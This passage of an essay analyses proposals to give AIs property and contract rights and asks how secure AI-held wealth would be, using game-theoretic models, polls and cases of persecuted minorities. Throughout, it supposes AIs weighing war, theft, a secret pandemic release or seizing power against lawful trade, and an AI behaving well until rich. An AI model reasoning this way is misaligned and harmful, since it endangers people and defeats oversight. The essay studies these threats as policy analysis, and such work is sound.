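A legal right not to be deleted is also unreliable. Suppose humans made AIs work for them but treated them well enough that the AIs got 1,500 and humans kept 3,500. AIs would then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000 to them. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would work. AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. And if humans did leave them alone, AIs would attack. Honouring the right is also a continuing burden on humans, so AIs would expect them to abandon it eventually.

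Trade avoids these problems because each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

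For this to work, Salib and Goldstein think AIs need the rights to make contracts, own what they earn, and sue people who damage them or their property. One of their historical warnings is about the Inquisition, which imprisoned Portuguese merchants of Jewish descent for their wealth. It took all the merchants' assets, so creditors could not recover their loans, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese.

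The model depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They leave out that a gain next year is usually worth less than the same gain today, and say that including this would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 today, and attacking yields more. The break-even point is 0.06 per cent. If the two sides trade every day, that works out at about 20 per cent a year, and they might be patient enough. If they trade once a year, almost nobody would be.

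Trade also doesn't remove the possibility of war. An AI that is sure humans will attack still does better by attacking first. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better only when the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, a chance of one in six is enough. The rights could therefore help keep a peace that both sides already expect, but they might not create one.

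The argument also requires humans to have something to sell, even after AIs become better than people at every job. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billings, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI might pay people to maintain its computers because its own computing time is too valuable to spend on maintenance.

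Whether it would do so depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips could gain by hiring people, because they don't need chips to live. If it were short of energy, which people do need, it would do better to seize the power supply, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their case would then fail.

### Would AIs respect property for fear of being next?

Guive Assadi thinks property rights could protect people even if nobody needed their work. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells AI labs simulated tasks for training their models, so his employer benefits from rapid progress in AI. But his proposal would not obviously suit its customers, because they would have to pay their AIs wages.

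In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi treats secure property as a convention that people keep because they would all be worse off if it collapsed. His example is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. He argues that they don't do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because every other state would then wonder whether it was next. People who expect to lose their property also stop working and investing, so there would be less for anyone to buy.

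AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave humans' property alone. Even if people lived on rent and dividends and did nothing useful, robbing them would frighten every other owner. Assadi would give these rights only to AIs with lasting goals, which he thought the leading models of early 2026 did not yet have.

He supports his claim with the Soviet policy of War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and took peasants' grain between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The seizures cannot account for all of that decline, because there was also a civil war. They also hit nearly everyone's property, so they are a poor guide to what happens when one group of owners robs another.

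The interviewer, Daniel Filan, made the related objection that property rights are useful because they encourage people to do productive things. If humans no longer did anything productive, AIs could exclude them and keep property rights for everyone who still worked. Other Americans can easily imagine themselves in the Alaskans' place, but a highly productive AI might see no resemblance between itself and an idle human.

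Assadi replied that an AI might not stay productive. He imagined three kinds of AI, the strongest of which propose to take everything from humans because humans are useless. The weakest would realise that better models would eventually make them useless too, leaving them in the same position as humans. He added that AIs might even want to retire and live on their savings, although he did not want to rest his case on that. He also asked why, if constant upgrades could keep AIs from becoming obsolete, humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be much easier to modify than humans.

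Assadi's reply works only if AIs expect that those who are safe now could become victims later, and people often don't expect this. Germany's economy recovered in the 1930s while the government was robbing Jews, because most Germans did not think they were next. Assadi quotes the pastor Martin Niemöller's poem about failing to speak up for other victims, and takes it as a lesson in why people should defend one another's rights. Niemöller's story also shows how long people can feel safe while the government attacks someone else. He had supported Hitler, and he began to object only when the persecution reached Christians of Jewish descent.

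Assadi replies that the line between humans and AIs will matter less if both own property under the same laws. Denying AIs rights would give them a common cause, and he points out that slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. That is a reasonable argument for including AIs, but it doesn't guarantee that AIs would want to keep including humans.

He admits that the convention would not restrain a single AI strong enough to defeat everyone else, or a group of AIs that could act together perfectly. The convention also needs time to take hold. If AI becomes powerful gradually, many AIs will have earned and saved under human laws before any could overthrow those laws. Assadi puts the chance of a sudden leap, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at only 5 to 10 per cent. He argues that developers could not add many chips in so short a time, and that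 the AI would have to produce all its own training data. Without such a leap, he expects AIs to work alongside people for a long time, because their skills are so uneven. In January 2026 models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight.

Assadi also expects wages to encourage companies to build AIs with good values. A company could recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to pay it back. But an AI that willingly hands its wages to its maker has little property to lose, and so less reason to defend property in general. His first argument therefore weakens as companies succeed in training such AIs.

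### Who would gain, and who would pay for harm?

The strongest reason not to let AIs own property is that they might end up owning most of it. An AI can work all day, copy itself and save nearly everything it earns. Suppose AIs started with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 10 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent. They would own half after about seventy years without breaking any law. Wealth also buys influence over governments, so people might lose political power.

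Arbel and colleagues answer that someone will collect the profits from automation in any case. Without a change in the law, that may well be the few companies that own the technology. If AI-run businesses held the wealth openly, governments could tax it and share it out. This is a fair point about who gets the money, but it assumes voters would still have the power to impose the tax.

Liability is a more immediate problem, because it is hard to tell which AI did what. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one made the decision. Ownership raises the same difficulty,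 because if an AI with a bank account copies itself seventeen times, the law needs a rule for which of them owns the money.

Their solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. Its owners would have to put their names on a public register, unlike the owners of many limited liability companies today. The A-corp, rather than any particular AI, would own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, so AIs would get less than Salib and Goldstein proposed in their earlier article.

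Each A-corp would have a secure digital key, and an AI's actions would count as the company's only if they were authorized with it. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions, such as allowing one copy to spend up to $100 and another only to look at the network settings. A bank would check the permission before making a payment, but would not need to know which copy had asked for it.

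Arbel and colleagues expect this arrangement to make AIs more careful. An A-corp that harmed someone could lose the money it needed to pursue its goals, so the AIs running it would have reason to obey the law and to keep other AIs that might waste its funds from gaining control of it. They think the law should eventually require any AI that does business with the public to act through an A-corp.

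The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, so if someone put $1,000 into an A-corp that then caused $1 million in damage, the victim might recover very little. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay in some cases, and that legislators could increase owners' liability if experience showed a need. Ohio's stricter bill would make users and owners responsible from the start, and would let victims pursue a parent company that had deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money to pay.

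Another danger is that an AI might behave well only until it was rich enough to do as it liked. Arbel and colleagues argue that such an AI would look for money anyway, and that wealth on a public register is easier to watch and confiscate than hidden wealth. Other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order might also help to stop it. But a government could confiscate a harmless AI's registered wealth just as easily. If AIs expected that, they would have less reason to rely on lawful trade, and Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on their doing so.

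## Would the same conditions protect wealth held by AI systems?

Suppose an AI system wants $10 million to keep itself running for twenty years and has no use for more. It could earn the money lawfully or try to steal it, and stealing has a 40 per cent chance of success. If its lawful savings face a 1 per cent risk of confiscation each year, they have an 82 per cent chance of lasting the twenty years, so the AI does better by obeying the law. At a risk of 5 per cent a year, the chance falls to 36 per cent, and stealing becomes the better choice.

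Secure property matters most for AIs with modest goals like this one. An AI that wanted as much money as possible might prefer a 40 per cent chance of stealing $1 trillion to a guaranteed $10 million.

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the argument to greedier AIs. Its example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. Fraud or theft could get such an AI shut down, so if it can own property, it will end up with more paperclips by working within the law. A commenter replied that an AI will look for ways around any law that limits it. AIs do not get sick, so even one that owned property might secretly release a pandemic if it expected to double its wealth in the aftermath. This is a good objection for AIs that always want more, but an AI that already had enough would gain nothing by doubling its wealth and would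 risk losing what it had.

Thompson (2026) models a similar choice in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. An AI that cares nothing for people wants zinc that they own. It buys the zinc if people are able and willing to punish theft severely enough. Thompson assumes that the AI keeps whatever it buys. If people might confiscate zinc it had paid for, trade would be worth less to the AI, and the same punishment would deter theft less.

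AI-held wealth here means assets that an AI owns, or controls in practice through a company, trust or human nominee. No AI has owned anything it could lose, so any forecast about such wealth is inferred from how people have treated other people.

### Whose title would a court protect?

At first, any wealth an AI controlled would legally belong to a company or a person, and courts would protect that owner against theft and unlawful seizure. This is the best reason to expect the rule of law to help. A government that wanted that wealth would have to change rules that every business relies on, or write one specifically for AI-run companies. Human shareholders could challenge such a rule in court, as Rustom Cooper did when India nationalised its banks.

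However, the court would be protecting the owner, whose interests may differ from the AI's. If shareholders decided to replace the AI and spend its savings on something else, the AI could not sue them.

Argentina may give AIs something closer to legal ownership. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (The Next Web, July 2026) described a government bill to create a "non-human corporation". AI agents could run such a company, which could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders. Nobody could then vote as a shareholder to replace the AI or pay themselves its savings. But the bill requires a human to be liable for the company's debts, and that person would probably insist on some control over its spending.

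A legislature that can create such a company can also abolish it, perhaps within weeks. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts twelve American states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI personhood, declare that AI is not conscious, or do something similar. Many of the bills have nearly the same wording, and they have met almost no organised opposition. The four that have become law don't take property from anyone, but they suggest that a ban on AI-held assets could pass easily in some states.

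An AI would also struggle to invoke the constitutional rights that protect human minorities, since these generally belong to persons. John Akar could at least cite Sierra Leone's bill of rights. An AI would have to rely on the rights of the company or person that held its assets.

Lucius Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 experts about how governments should treat AI systems that may have minds. Most thought it was too soon to legislate. *Digital minds governance*, their summary of the interviews, describes two possibilities: larger historical forces may eventually overwhelm the effects of today's laws, or those laws may create arrangements that are hard to reverse. Such lasting arrangements could help AIs as well as harm them. Hardly anyone would lose money if governments suddenly banned AI-run companies in their first few years, but many people would if banks, suppliers and pension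 funds had done business with those companies for thirty years.

### Influence without votes

An AI cannot vote, stand for office or marry into a ruling family. Any political influence it had would come through its owners, its customers and people who sympathised with it.

An AI system's owners could be powerful allies. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, a newsletter about AI consciousness by Will, Mitch and colleagues, reports that Missouri's Senate passed a bill against AI personhood in early May 2026, but the state's House killed it after businesses objected. So companies can block laws about AI even when no one campaigns for AIs themselves.

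These companies were presumably protecting their own interests, which only partly overlap with an AI's. A company and its AI would both lose if the government confiscated the company's assets, but the company would gain if the law stopped the AI from keeping any of its earnings. Rulers who marry into a minority have a personal reason to protect its income, but an AI company has no such reason to care how much its AI keeps.

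Political patrons are another possible source of protection. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted the non-human corporation in the Financial Times and promised to leave AI unregulated and tax it lightly. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that legal personhood would give AI agents access to the financial and political system. An AI that put its savings in Argentina because of Milei's promise would be relying on one politician, as Jamil Sahid Mohamed did in Sierra Leone, and the next president might share Harari's view.

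AI rights also have organised opponents. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* announces a declaration of 33 principles, including that AI should not have legal personhood. According to Will and colleagues, hundreds of people signed it, such as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Most Americans seem unlikely to defend AI rights either. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. The questions were about AI systems that could feel pleasure and pain, which are probably the ones people would treat most generously. Even so, rights such as citizenship and voting were among the least popular protections in both groups. About half of the public, but only 35 per cent of the researchers, supported rights to things like energy and maintenance. People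 were much less willing to protect such AIs than to protect animals or the environment, and roughly as willing as they were to protect businesses.

The comparison with businesses is more encouraging for property than for other rights. Businesses have no vote, and plenty of people dislike them, yet the law protects their property fairly well in most rich countries. People could treat AI-held wealth the same way without thinking of AIs as fellow citizens.

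Other surveys are less encouraging. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66 per cent of a representative sample of 1,099 Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI in late 2024, up from 58 per cent in 2021. Even people who have used AI for emotional support disagree about AI rights. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports that, of 353 such people surveyed in September 2025, 38 per cent thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 34 per cent thought no AI should ever have any, and 8 per cent thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights like a human's. The margin of error is nearly seven points, so it is unclear which of the two main views was more common. The questions in these surveys were about rights in general or AIs that can feel, so the answers are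 only indirect evidence about property.

The latest polls on AI in general show widespread unease. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). About two-thirds opposed building new data centres. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports another poll that month, in which 64 per cent agreed that AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, though people worried much more about humans using AI to hurt others.

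CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, and were hopeful about its scientific benefits, so this unease is not the same as hatred. But a politician who proposed confiscating AI-held wealth would probably find many supporters and lose few votes. AI systems cannot vote, so they lack even the protection that American Jews had in the 1930s, when they had enough votes in New York to make attacking them risky.

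### Growth that reaches other people

Advanced AI could make economies grow much faster, which might make people worry less about what AIs own. Bramoullé and Morault's model shows why this would depend on who receives the gains.

Suppose AI systems are the rich minority, earning 300 while the human majority earns 150, and the rulers' rents are 40, as in the earlier examples. A 50 per cent tax on the AIs brings the rulers 75 and wastes another 75, so the rulers have 115 and the AIs keep 150. The AIs are then a richer target than the rulers, so people would attack them without the rulers' encouragement. If violence destroyed none of the wealth, the majority would end up with 300, its own 150 and the AIs' 150. The majority would therefore gain from an attack unless violence destroyed at least half of that 300.

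Now suppose the majority earns 900 and the AIs still earn 300. The majority would risk 900 to gain 150, so an attack pays only if violence would destroy less than 150/1,050, or about 14 per cent.

As long as AI income is more than four times the rulers' rents, only the ratio of AI income to the majority's income matters. If AIs earn *m* times as much as the majority, an attack is profitable when violence would destroy less than *m*/(2 + *m*).

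| AI income | Majority income | An attack pays if violence would destroy less than |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 50% |
| 300 | 900 | 14% |
| 900 | 900 | 33% |
| 180 | 270 | 25% |

In the last row, people receive 40 per cent of what the AIs were earning in the first. Sharing the income makes the AIs much safer, even though total income is the same.

Economists disagree about how large a share people would receive. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that it depends on whether AI can do all the essential mental work. They assume that production requires both physical capital, such as buildings, chips and robots, and mental work by people or AI. In their model, if AI can do only some of the essential mental work, people move to the rest, where they are scarce and well paid. Labour's share of income may fall for a while before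 settling at a stable level. If AI can do all the essential work, labour's share falls towards zero and almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital.

These results follow from the assumptions, and Growiec and colleagues do not estimate when either would happen. Workers can also become richer while their share of income falls. If labour's share drops from 60 to 10 per cent while the economy grows tenfold, workers earn two-thirds more than before. But if a rich minority receives all the other income in both periods, the level of destruction needed to deter an attack rises from 25 to 82 per cent. In the model, the minority therefore becomes less safe as its income grows faster than the workers' income.

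People could also receive income from capital, but ownership is already much more concentrated than earnings. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything.

In one of their scenarios, AIs respect human property but build up their own capital, and the human share of the economy gradually shrinks to almost nothing. They say that whether the gains go to foreigners or to AIs makes no difference to inequality within a country. It may not make much political difference either. Ivorians tolerated the large profits of Lebanese traders while cocoa incomes were rising, and became more hostile when those incomes fell.

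Growiec and colleagues think the best remedy would be to give everyone either an equal stake in capital, which they could not sell, or a regular payment funded by a tax on capital. Either could make AI-held wealth safer if it came partly from AI-run companies, because looting those companies would then reduce people's income. The Tata Trusts may give Indians a similar reason to leave Tata Sons alone. The protection would be weaker if a government could confiscate the companies and keep making the payments.

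The model covers only dictatorships, and it is about violence, whereas an attack on AI-held wealth would probably come through a law. Freezing a bank account might destroy almost nothing, so even the AIs in the 14 per cent example would be in danger. A mob could wreck a data centre but would have trouble carrying off anything valuable. The figures are useful for comparing ways of sharing the gains from AI, but they don't measure how likely an attack is.

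### How many AIs, and how much wealth?

Small size would mean something different for AIs than for Parsis, because it is unclear what to count as one AI. A single model can run as thousands of copies in the morning and none in the evening. Anyone who wanted to take AIs' wealth would care more about how much they held in total than about how many of them there were.

That total could be small for some time. If AIs in the United States held $1 billion, that would be roughly $3 for each of about 340 million Americans. Few people would care about a sum that small, or even notice it if it were spread across many ordinary companies. AIs with modest goals might keep their holdings small indefinitely, because they would have no reason to keep saving once they had enough.

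But if AI systems held $10 trillion, dividing it up would give each American about $29,000, which is well worth voting for. An AI that kept its own savings modest could not prevent other AIs from saving that much, and people might not distinguish between them. Amin, for example, expelled Ugandan Asians of every religion.

Rumours could also exaggerate AI-held wealth, as they once exaggerated the number of Lebanese in Ivory Coast. AIs would be even harder to count, and their wealth would be easy to confuse with that of the companies that build them. Someone who sees a vast data centre being built nearby may assume it is AI wealth without checking who owns it. A public register of AI-run companies would help to correct exaggerated claims.

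Small minorities have usually competed with other people in only a few trades, but a single AI model can do legal research, bookkeeping and programming. People in many occupations could therefore blame AIs for lost work even if AIs owned very little.

### Whether people could replace an AI owner

A government that confiscated an AI's savings might lose the AI's future work, which could be worth far more than the savings. Thompson makes a related argument about people living under an AI too powerful to punish. He writes that the AI "cannot steal that which does not yet exist", so people could threaten to produce only what they needed to survive. The AI would then have to pay them in advance. He also argues that a patient AI with no rivals would take only part of what people made, because taking everything would leave it less to take later.

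Both arguments also apply with the roles reversed. If people depended on AIs that would work only if they could keep their pay, a patient government would gain more by taxing the AIs than by seizing their wealth.

The weakness is that people could replace an AI much more easily than they could replace a merchant. In the earlier example of Jha's theory, a patient local gained 50 by robbing a useful outsider but lost future trade worth 100. If he could replace the outsider with another supplier who was 80 per cent as good, he would lose only 20, so the robbery would leave him 30 better off.

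An AI would be easier to replace than a Muslim merchant of medieval Gujarat, who could not be copied along with his contacts in Mecca. A competing company's model might easily be 80 per cent as good, and a copy of the same model would be just as good. An AI's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and whoever has the weights can run it on other computers. The owner might also retrain the AI to work without wanting pay, which nobody could have done to the merchant.

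Copying would also lower what AIs could earn. In Growiec and colleagues' model, AI software's share of income eventually falls towards zero, even if AI does all the mental work. Software can spread to every available computer, so computers become the scarce resource people pay for. To stay rich, an AI would therefore need to own chips, robots or other physical capital, which is easy to seize.

Some AIs might be harder to replace because they have years of private records about their customers or, like the cochineal growers of colonial Mexico, do work that nobody else can check. But people would have good reason to worry about an AI whose work they could not check, and might shut it down.

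An AI-run company might also be able to move lawfully to a friendlier country. If Argentina passes its bill, for example, a company could register there and shift its investments. Growiec and colleagues note that capital moves much more easily than workers do, so countries would need to cooperate to tax it effectively. Competition for AI businesses could discourage governments from confiscating them, much as Thompson expects people's freedom to move between rival AIs to limit how much each AI takes.

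This protection has limits. An AI can move its registration and money, but it still needs computers, which are in some country and subject to its laws. Its home government could also limit how much wealth it took out, as Kenya did with departing Asians. If the threat to leave kept taxes low, governments would have less to share with the majority, who would then resent the AIs' wealth more wherever it stayed.

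### The closest historical case

Of the three minorities, AIs would at first most resemble the Lebanese of West Africa, particularly those in Liberia, who leased their land and were not citizens. An AI would likewise need permission to do business, and would run on computers that someone else owned. The Lebanese had advantages an AI would lack, including legal title to their stock, relatives abroad and often a second passport.

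In one respect, an AI's position would be closer to that of Jews in the medieval Holy Roman Empire, whom rulers protected while they could tax the profits from Jewish lending. An AI's owner would have a similar reason to protect the AI's wealth, and might lose that reason if a cheaper model appeared or a rival could claim the profits.

Even an uncertain permission to hold wealth might be enough for some AIs. If the risk of confiscation were 5 per cent a year, an AI that needed its money for only two years would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping it that long. An AI with a modest goal that took fifty years to achieve would have only about an 8 per cent chance. So uncertain permission would give AIs a reason to obey the law if their goals were short-term, but a much weaker one if they planned further ahead.

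AI-held wealth could come to resemble Parsi or Jewish wealth if the law let AIs hold property in their own names and most people owned a share of what AIs produced. Public opinion would probably have to change too. Attitudes toward American Jews improved quickly after 1945, but hundreds of thousands of them had just served in the war alongside other Americans, and they could already vote.

A crisis could make wealth held by AI systems less secure. The danger would be greatest if many people lost their jobs while the government was weak, since in the Russian Empire economic and political trouble were far more dangerous together than either was alone. A serious crime by one AI could also turn people against the rest, as Indira Gandhi's assassination turned mobs against Delhi's Sikhs. An AI that had always obeyed the law might have no better way than those Sikhs did to show that it was different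 from the offender.
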